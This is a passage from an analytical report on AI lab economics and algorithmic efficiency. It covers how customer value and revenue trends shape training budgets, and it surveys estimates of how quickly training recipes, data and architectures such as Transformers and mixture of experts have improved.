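The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that the model never corrects one, so a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues found that the first two assumptions often fail. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers for the words named at each turn. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best one, which had 32 billion parameters, was getting fewer than half of the totals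 right. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models can also notice and correct their mistakes, so one that checks its work well may finish a long task despite modest accuracy at each step.

Larger models could carry out considerably longer tasks in these tests, which supports the case for scale. But the researchers tested at most four model sizes from any one family, too few to fit a scaling law, and reasoning before answering stopped earlier mistakes from causing new ones, while larger size did not. DeepSeek's V3, which answered directly, could not complete even four steps in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. A lab can evidently make a model much better at long tasks without a larger pretraining run.

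We can still ask how much compounding would change a lab's budget if the simple formula held. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step is proportional to the model's error above the floor, and that this error follows a scaling law with an exponent of about 0.154. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate then takes about 90 times as much compute, which roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete. Whether the condition for higher spending is met then depends on what customers pay for.

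| What customers pay for | How value depends on effective compute x | Change in best budget after a twofold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes per step, at a fixed price for each one avoided | A constant minus b × x^(−0.154) | Falls about 9% |
| Each halving of the error rate, at a fixed price | Logarithm of x | None |
| Length of task completed, at a fixed price per step | x^0.154 | Rises about 13% |

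The same technical progress can thus lead a lab to cut its budget or raise it, depending on what its customers value. A company that uses AI to sort invoices may care about the number of mistakes, while one that wants software written overnight may care about how long a task the model can complete. Even in the last row, if value rose with the square of task length, a twofold gain would raise the budget by only about 36%.

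Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model's value might rise with the length of the tasks it can do, because employers pay people for their time. But an employer pays about the same for two one-day jobs as for one two-day job. If a customer can divide a project into short pieces and check each one, a model that can do the whole project mainly saves the customer that checking. The ability to do longer tasks is worth more when the work is hard to divide or takes an expert to check.

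### What customers have paid

The leading labs' revenue growth is consistent with each further improvement in models being worth more than the last. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. It rose by about $4 billion in 2024, $24 billion in 2025 and $75 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. If the labs' effective compute grew by a similar factor each year, each doubling of compute came with a larger increase in revenue than the one before.

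You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents, which passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar surge with ChatGPT. Its revenue rose from a reported $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion a year in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Barnett's argument predicts this pattern when models open up new markets, but the pattern also allows for saturation after each surge. Nobody knows how many such thresholds remain. You and Bye point out that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's entire world economy in about six years, so growth must slow unless AI transforms the economy first.

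Revenue growth slowed in the second half of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI's revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and insiders blamed the stall on customers who had not increased their spending.

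Observers connected both slowdowns to the quality of each company's models relative to its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus that summer while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip. The Journal report partly blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI released the model in mid-November, halfway through the second of the two flat months. OpenAI says it is still "rapidly growing" and that annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Annualized revenue is an informal measure, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates it.

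If customers switch when a rival's model is better, a lab has a strong reason to stay ahead. But some of what it earns by staying ahead comes from customers it takes from competitors, and a training method that every lab adopts doesn't help one lab take customers from another.

### Prices and market shares

How much more buyers will pay for the best model than for the next best would measure the value of quality more directly than total revenue does. The available figures mostly show prices falling. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts also lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the growth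 must have come from greater use rather than higher prices. Better models may well have increased use, but lower prices may have too.

Cheaper competitors put some pressure on the leading labs. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that openly released models are pushing down the price of inference by 30% to 50% a year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that by June 2026 some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models. We would expect this if a growing share of tasks no longer needed the best model.

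Most of the money nevertheless goes to a few companies with leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the revenue of 34 top AI startups, according to an analysis The Decoder reported in mid-2026, though that group leaves out large companies such as Google. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers of cheaper open models have often matched the leaders' capabilities in less than a year, so a lead of some months appears to be worth a great deal. Reputation, customer support, or Western companies' reluctance to use Chinese software could also explain part of the difference.

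The number of users is a poor guide to revenue. The market research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and only 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet Anthropic's revenue has overtaken OpenAI's, although Anthropic's practice of counting sales through cloud platforms in full exaggerates the difference. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for the tokens they use, and a smaller part from subscriptions. A relatively small group of heavy users can therefore bring in more revenue than a much larger group of light users, and the heavy users are the most likely to care about a better model.

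### From revenue to the next training run

A lab deciding on its next training run needs to know how much more it would earn with the new model than without it. Suppose it earns $60 billion a year now and expects to earn $75 billion with the new model. If its revenue would have reached $70 billion anyway as more businesses adopted the current model, the new one adds $5 billion, before the cost of serving the extra customers. If $3 billion of that comes from customers who switched from a rival, the lab could lose it as soon as the rival catches up.

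Wider adoption could account for much of the leading labs' revenue growth so far. You and Bye think the labs' revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. For them, the open question is whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or demand for frontier AI as a whole will level off. Past growth is a useful guide to the value of a better model only if each new level does start its own wave.

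Revenue also leaves out costs. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, but its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, partly because of expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations. A model may also succeed because of better post-training or a better product, in which case its revenue doesn't show that a larger training run would have paid for itself.

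Following the same customers over time removes one of these problems, because it excludes new customers. Sacra, a private research firm, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure usually compares a group of customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, so Anthropic's existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold. Spending would grow far less in a saturated market. But a company would also spend about nine times as much if it gave the same coding agent to nine times as many of its engineers, even if the model had not improved.

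## How quickly have recipes become more efficient?

The effect of an efficiency gain on a lab's budget depends on the size of the gain and on how much a better model is worth. Most published estimates imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by at least half each year, and some imply that it falls by a factor of ten or more.

Researchers report the pace either as a halving time or as a yearly factor. If the compute needed for some level of performance halves every 8 months, it halves 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times a year, which is a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Matching the performance of a $100 million run would then cost about $35 million a year later, if chip prices stayed the same.

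### Following a fixed score

The simpler of the two main ways to measure efficiency gains is to choose a level of performance, find the first model that reached it, and track the least compute any later model needed to match it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, a newer design could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. This means the compute required halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. The figure depends partly on how efficiently AlexNet's developers had trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, the gain would have been 30-fold.

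This method needs little theory, but it often relies on a handful of models, and its results depend on the score chosen. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models and found a halving time of about 15 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, 7 for Gopher and 6 for GPT-2. Short gaps between releases can produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute for similar performance. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

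Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given score fell about twofold a year at one score level and 30,000-fold a year at another. The median was 16-fold and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher also considers other studies, and his best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

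Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that these numbers resulted largely from including two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, which left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average to 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still thinks the estimate is too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because reasoning models use more compute at inference to reach the same score. But Shah agrees that the older figure of about 3 is too low for this kind of progress.

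Scher calls this catch-up progress, to distinguish it from progress at the frontier. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can often train on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. A leading lab deciding on its next run needs to know how much more capable a new recipe would make its model. Past models can't show this directly, because the comparison requires a very large model trained with an old recipe, which labs have little reason to produce.

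### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses all the available models, including those whose scores don't match. Researchers fit a formula that predicts performance from the date and the resources a developer used, and treat the improvement associated with the date as progress in recipes. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Their summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, reports a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed roughly 45% of the improvement in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

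For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues adapted the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted standard collections of text. In simplified form, their formula is

L = A ÷ (N × e^(g × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(h × t))^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are numbers to fit. A newer recipe makes a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, and g and h are the rates at which this advantage grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of e^(g + h) a year. Ho and colleagues could not separate g from h reliably, but their sum was better determined. It implies a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7 times a year, with a 95%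 confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be 22,000-fold. This often-quoted figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain close to that large. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues conclude that this growth improved performance more than better recipes did.

The hard part is dividing the credit between compute and recipes, because both improved at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how much depends on this division. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted

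capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much capability more compute brings under a fixed recipe, and b rises as recipes improve. To estimate k, they used families of Meta's Llama models that share a recipe but differ in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better recipes was therefore worth e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 times as much compute.

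A lower k means compute explains less of the rise in capability and recipes explain more. The yearly gain is fourfold with k from the Llama 2 family alone and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1. A fit to every model, ignoring families, gave about threefold. That is probably too low, because larger models also tend to be newer, so the fit attributes some of the progress in recipes to compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. The evaluation group METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In two families of models, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. Time horizons have grown faster than the growth of compute would predict at this rate, and the difference implies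 that recipes improved about 3.5-fold a year.

| Study | Models | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7× | Not calculated here |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 100 image classifiers | Statistical model | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
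| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ten capability levels from the same data | Fixed score | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed score | 16× (median) | 2–200× (overall guess) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Models with METR time horizons | Statistical model | 3.5× | 2–37× |

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a lead author of both language-model studies by Ho and colleagues, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess is a 10-fold gain a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says the number might change from day to day. The agreement between different methods is one reason to think that progress is at least severalfold a year, but the methods are not fully independent, because the three 2025 studies all rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.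 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for a gain of 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists no newer estimate of the yearly rate than Ho's.

### When better recipes and larger runs go together

The 2024 statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good recipes in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is unlikely, and that labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their recipes are. As a result, the model can overestimate or underestimate how quickly recipes have become more efficient.

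If the labs with the best recipes also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes only the amount of data and the date, so it attributes some of the recipes' effect to data and underestimates progress in recipes. If labs with better recipes instead use less data, because they don't need more to beat their rivals, the formula overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between recipe quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

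The direction of the error therefore depends on how labs respond to better recipes, which is the question this report asks. The standard estimates are probably too low if better recipes lead labs to train on a larger scale, but they are too high if labs use the recipes to economize.

One piece of evidence from Whitfill suggests that estimates of the rate of progress are too high. In experiments that hold the recipe fixed, error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' formula gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Applying this correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and cut the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to about 1.12-fold.

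This would be a severe correction, but the case for it is weak. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the gap arises because most of their models fall in a size range where scaling laws with quite different exponents look alike. A better test would be an experiment that assigns recipes and compute budgets independently of each other.

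### The missing figures for post-training

Estimates based on how well a model predicts text mostly miss improvements from post-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it any better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Benchmark scores do reflect these improvements, but calculating a compute-equivalent gain also requires knowing how much compute went into them, which labs rarely publish for post-training. A researcher who counts only pretraining compute will overestimate the efficiency of a model trained with extensive reinforcement learning.

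The available figures are mostly rough. Ho's review lists an informal estimate from Anthropic of 3-fold a year, given without reasoning, and an earlier analysis that put the gains from individual post-training techniques at 5-fold to 30-fold. Another Epoch AI study found that early reasoning models brought about a 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues put the gain from the Transformer at about 7-fold, with a range of 3 to 46.

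A reasoning model also writes out long chains of thought before it answers, so inference uses up part of the apparent savings in training. A lab with few users might accept that trade, while one with hundreds of millions might prefer a more expensive training run.

### Better data or better models?

A 10-fold gain each year would make DeepSeek's V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain this, since the two models have broadly similar designs. Some of the gain could come from innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. Ho also gives weight to the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

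Early language models learned mainly from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter those pages heavily, generate synthetic examples and pay experts to write problems and solutions for the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Surge AI, which sells training data to labs, passed $1 billion in revenue in 2025. Better data may not fully explain the gains, though, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

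Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to settle the question, and predicted that data would matter more than design. An experiment from September 2026 did this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters picked one public dataset and one openly available model design, meaning the architecture, optimizer and settings. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first dataset, OpenWebText, contained pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the last, UltraFineWeb, contained pages that a trained classifier had selected as likely to improve a model.

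The researchers trained combinations of these designs and datasets with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best balance between model size and data at each budget. They could not compare the models' errors on text because the models had learned from different text, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed to match the 2019 baseline by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 times a year, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 times a year. Changing both together cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give. The experimenters describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because separate effects of data and design explain 88% of the variation in scores, but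 the compute savings evidently overlap.

These runs used about a millionth of GPT-4's training compute, and the balance could be different for frontier models. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas large ones may learn more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality. Some design improvements may also help only in large models or with long inputs. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Training on the Pile, a newer dataset that includes patents, code and scientific papers, gave worse results than training on OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with ordinary multiple-choice questions. The experiment left out post-training, synthetic data and text written by experts. Its newer datasets are mostly better selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text.

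The experimenters also doubt that saved compute is the right measure of research on model design. Much of this research removes obstacles to very large runs, which can become unstable, run out of memory or leave some chips idle while others finish. Such an improvement might save no compute in a small run but still let a lab train on many more chips. The estimates above would not include its contribution to larger runs.

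Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reached a similar view of model design from published research. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. An earlier version put the figure at 3-fold to 5-fold, but Byrnes raised it after readers pointed to many uncounted techniques in recent Chinese models. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, presents the estimate as tentative.

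Byrnes also considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might be the product of four factors: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more efficiently. Only the data and the algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the result of the September experiment, but it adds little evidence because Byrnes chose the factors to show that the total was plausible.

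The same distinction may partly explain a higher estimate from Amodei, who guessed in January 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold. Amodei included ways of running a model more efficiently on the hardware, which Byrnes suspects leads to double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers utilization from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore utilization to 60%, they make each chip 1.5 times as productive. An outside observer would see only more chips at the same utilization as before, and would already have counted the whole improvement as growth in compute.

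### From a yearly rate to a budget

These studies only compare models that developers released, so none of them measures how labs respond to a better recipe. Fast yearly efficiency gains could lead to larger training runs, or to many small models that match the previous year's best.

But the rate affects how large any response would be, unless the value curve is logarithmic. In the version of Hao and Merrill's model where the top price is proportional to quality, a 1.57-fold annual gain would raise a lab's best budget by about 21%, a threefold gain would raise it by 60%, and a tenfold gain would multiply it by about 2.7.

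## Do efficiency gains grow with the size of the run?

A new training method might halve the compute needed for a small model and cut the compute for a large one to a tenth. The budget calculations so far have assumed the same factor at every size. If the gain grows with the size of the run, performance rises more steeply with compute, which gives a lab an extra reason to choose a larger run.

### What a growing gain does to the budget

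Suppose the compute-equivalent gain depends on compute C in this way:

gain = g × (C ÷ C₀)^d

Here C₀ is the size of the run the lab had planned, g is the gain at that size, and d sets how quickly the gain grows. Effective compute then grows as C^(1+d). If d is 0.2, a run with ten times the compute has about 16 times the effective compute.

On Amodei's illustrative coding curve, a uniform twofold efficiency gain adds six points at any budget. If the gain is 2 at $10 million and d is 0.2, the gain rises to 3.2 at $100 million and adds ten points there. Moving from the smaller budget to the larger then adds 24 points instead of 20, so the move is worth more to the lab even if it values every point equally.

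The rule for the best budget changes accordingly. One percent more compute now brings about (1 + d)% more effective compute, so

spending = (1 + d) × x × V′(x)

where x is effective compute and V′ the slope of the value curve, as before. The table compares two new recipes for a lab whose best budget was $100 million. Both have a gain of 2 at that size.

| How value depends on effective compute x | Best budget if the gain is uniform | Best budget if the gain grows with d = 0.2 |
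|---|---|---|
| Proportional to x^0.5 | $200 million | $375 million |
| Logarithm of x | $100 million | $120 million |
| Linear in a power-law error, exponent 0.093 | $94 million | $111 million |
| A constant minus b/x | $71 million | $79 million |

A gain that grows with the size of the run leads to a larger budget in every row than a uniform gain does. In the second row, the budget rises instead of staying the same, and in the third it rises instead of falling slightly. But the effect happens only once. If the lab later finds a recipe that is uniformly better than this one, the budget stays at $120 million under a logarithmic value curve.

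### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose small Transformers supplied the exponent of 0.093, tested whether efficiency gains grow with the size of the run. It compared Transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer processes all the pieces of a passage together and relates each one to those before it.

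The researchers trained a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without four later refinements, and an LSTM built to good practice from 2017. The Transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. The researchers trained every model on the same web text and tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, separately for each design. They then fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

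Error above the floor fell with training compute C as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer, C^(−0.089) for the retro version and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the weakest performance in the comparison, and 29 times as much to reach the strongest. But the later refinements hardly changed the exponent. Their separate effects multiply to a 3.55-fold efficiency gain, but together they gave only a 1.33-fold gain.

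The other gain that grows with the size of the run came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data. Under a 2020 scaling law, usually named after lead author Jared Kaplan, most additional compute should go into larger models. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Following the earlier law wastes little compute in small runs, but it leaves very large models short of data. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which the correction gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24.

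Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that size, replacing LSTMs with Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the correction gives 3.7-fold, and the innovations they treat as equally effective at every size give about 2.6-fold. Together these make a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. The first two gains, which grow with the size of the run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for dividing credit among factors that multiply. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the decade's progress may have amounted to only about a 20-fold gain.

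The slopes within the tested range look reliable, but the 3,360-fold figure depends on extrapolating from test runs of at most roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the true difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still pass through the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP, the figure could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The estimate for the 2022 correction assumes that developers had followed the Kaplan rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they had.

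A steeper slope doesn't guarantee a larger budget either. If a lab's income rises linearly as error falls, the fitted curves imply that an extra dollar of compute earns more with a Transformer than with an LSTM only in runs smaller than roughly 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. In larger runs, the Transformer's error is already so low that an extra dollar reduces it by less than it would reduce the LSTM's.

### One set of models, two rates of progress

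When an efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on the recipe used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, all trained with the same recipe but each with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because larger runs gain more from using a Transformer instead of an LSTM. But their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so progress measured that way is zero.

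This matters for the loop because it is easy to count the same improvement twice. Measured in LSTM compute, the effective compute of a Transformer run grows as C^1.39, since 0.093 ÷ 0.067 is 1.39. That sounds like a strong reason to train on a larger scale. But error falls only as the −0.067 power of LSTM compute, and combining the two gives

(C^1.39)^(−0.067) = C^(−0.093)

which is the ordinary scaling law for Transformers. A lab that plans its runs with this law has already taken the Transformer's growing advantage into account. The advantage over LSTMs may be ten times larger in its next run than in its last one, but nobody was going to train an LSTM.

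The value of d in the budget rule therefore has to come from comparing the new recipe with the one the lab would otherwise use. With a logarithmic value curve, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers justified a one-time budget increase of about 39%, but it gives no lab a reason to increase its budget today.

### Mixture of experts

Among more recent changes, the evidence of a growing gain is clearest for mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek used for V3. Experiments that vary the amount of compute suggest that its gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, based on earlier literature.

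A mixture-of-experts design can hurt performance in very small runs. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models using 10 million parameters at a time did worse than ordinary, or "dense", models when both trained on 200 million tokens, but better when both trained on 4 billion.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, measured the gain more systematically in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models and estimated how much compute a dense model would need to match each mixture-of-experts design. For a design that activates about 3% of its experts, their formula predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. It also implies that this gain rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, so d is about 0.1. As a check, they trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens. It slightly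 outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, using less than a seventh of the computation.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) estimates a much larger gain, 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10^25. A doubling over five factors of ten corresponds to a d of only about 0.06. The paper also explains why an earlier study predicted that dense models would outperform mixture-of-experts models at large sizes. That study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was far too little for the largest models, and short training hurts mixture-of-experts models more. When each design gets the amount of data that suits it, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale.

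The two teams agree that the gain grows slowly with the size of the run, but their estimates of the gain differ severalfold. The higher figures at 10^25 FLOP are extrapolations from models with at most 3.7 billion parameters. With a logarithmic value curve and a d of 0.06 to 0.1, switching from a dense design would raise a lab's best budget by 6% to 10%. The savings in dollars may be smaller than those in FLOP, because a model with many experts needs more memory and more communication between chips.

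*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. From published results, it estimates gains of 20-fold to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7-fold to 11-fold for mixture of experts, and it classes both as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent changes give about 1.7-fold each: layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary position encoding, which gives a Transformer information about how far apart words are.

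They also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for a fixed number of steps.

| Change to the baseline | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

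The first two rows show methods that reduce the memory or arithmetic needed to relate words to each other. Sanderson and colleagues classed both as compute-dependent, and both did less harm in the larger model, but neither produced a gain. The figure for sparse attention is puzzling because the larger model ended with a lower error than the baseline, which should mean a gain above one. The supposedly compute-independent changes gave much smaller gains in the larger model, and their combined gain fell by almost half. With only two model sizes and short training runs, the experiment can't establish a trend, but it supports shrinking gains at least as well as growing ones.

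### Gains that shrink

Some improvements become less useful as runs grow, which makes d negative. Researchers have often claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers at several model sizes. The best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

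Data filtering may have the same weakness. In the September 2026 experiment, newer, mostly better-filtered datasets saved more compute than newer model designs. But a strict filter removes most of the text, and a model trained in a large enough run may learn something from the discarded text.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this with a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Each model could go over its text many times. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to benefit from the pages the filters removed, but models with 330 million or more eventually did better on the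 whole sample than on any filtered version.

The researchers even added documents whose words had been shuffled. Large models trained for long enough usually improved, probably because a shuffled page still shows which words tend to occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without losing what it learned from good text, while a small model has to trade one off against the other.

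Labs still have reason to filter their training data today. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on all the data would start to outperform training on data selected by one common filter at around 10^30 FLOP. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2,000 times less. The projection covers only dense models without synthetic data or post-training. If it is roughly right, strict filters will save less compute as runs grow, and small experiments will overstate the savings for a leading lab.

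*Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier, which seems to conflict with the idea that efficiency gains grow with the size of the run. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in algorithms raised efficiency 7.5-fold. These results don't directly test whether a given recipe helps large runs more. A developer that can't afford a larger run has to improve its recipe to make progress, so recipes could matter most below the frontier even if each one saved more compute in a large run.

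### Making large runs possible

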